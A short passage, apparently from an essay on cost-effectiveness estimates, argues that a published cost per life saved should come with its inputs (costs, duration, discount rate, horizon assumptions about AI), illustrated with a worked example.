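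A published figure of $100 per life is of little use to a reader who thinks the preparation will work for six years instead of 20. If the estimate also gives the cost of $100 million and the 50,000 expected lives a year, the reader can work out the answer, about $330 per life. To make that possible, an estimate should state:

- the expected benefit of one effective year, and any change in the annual risk over time
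- how long the preparation takes to finish, how long it then works, and whether the benefit fades or ends on a particular date
- the initial cost and the yearly cost of upkeep
- the evaluation period and the discount rate, with each part of the rate shown separately
- how far the horizon already allows for AI, and how useful the preparation would be after AI arrives
- the alternative use of the money, and the horizon behind its estimated value
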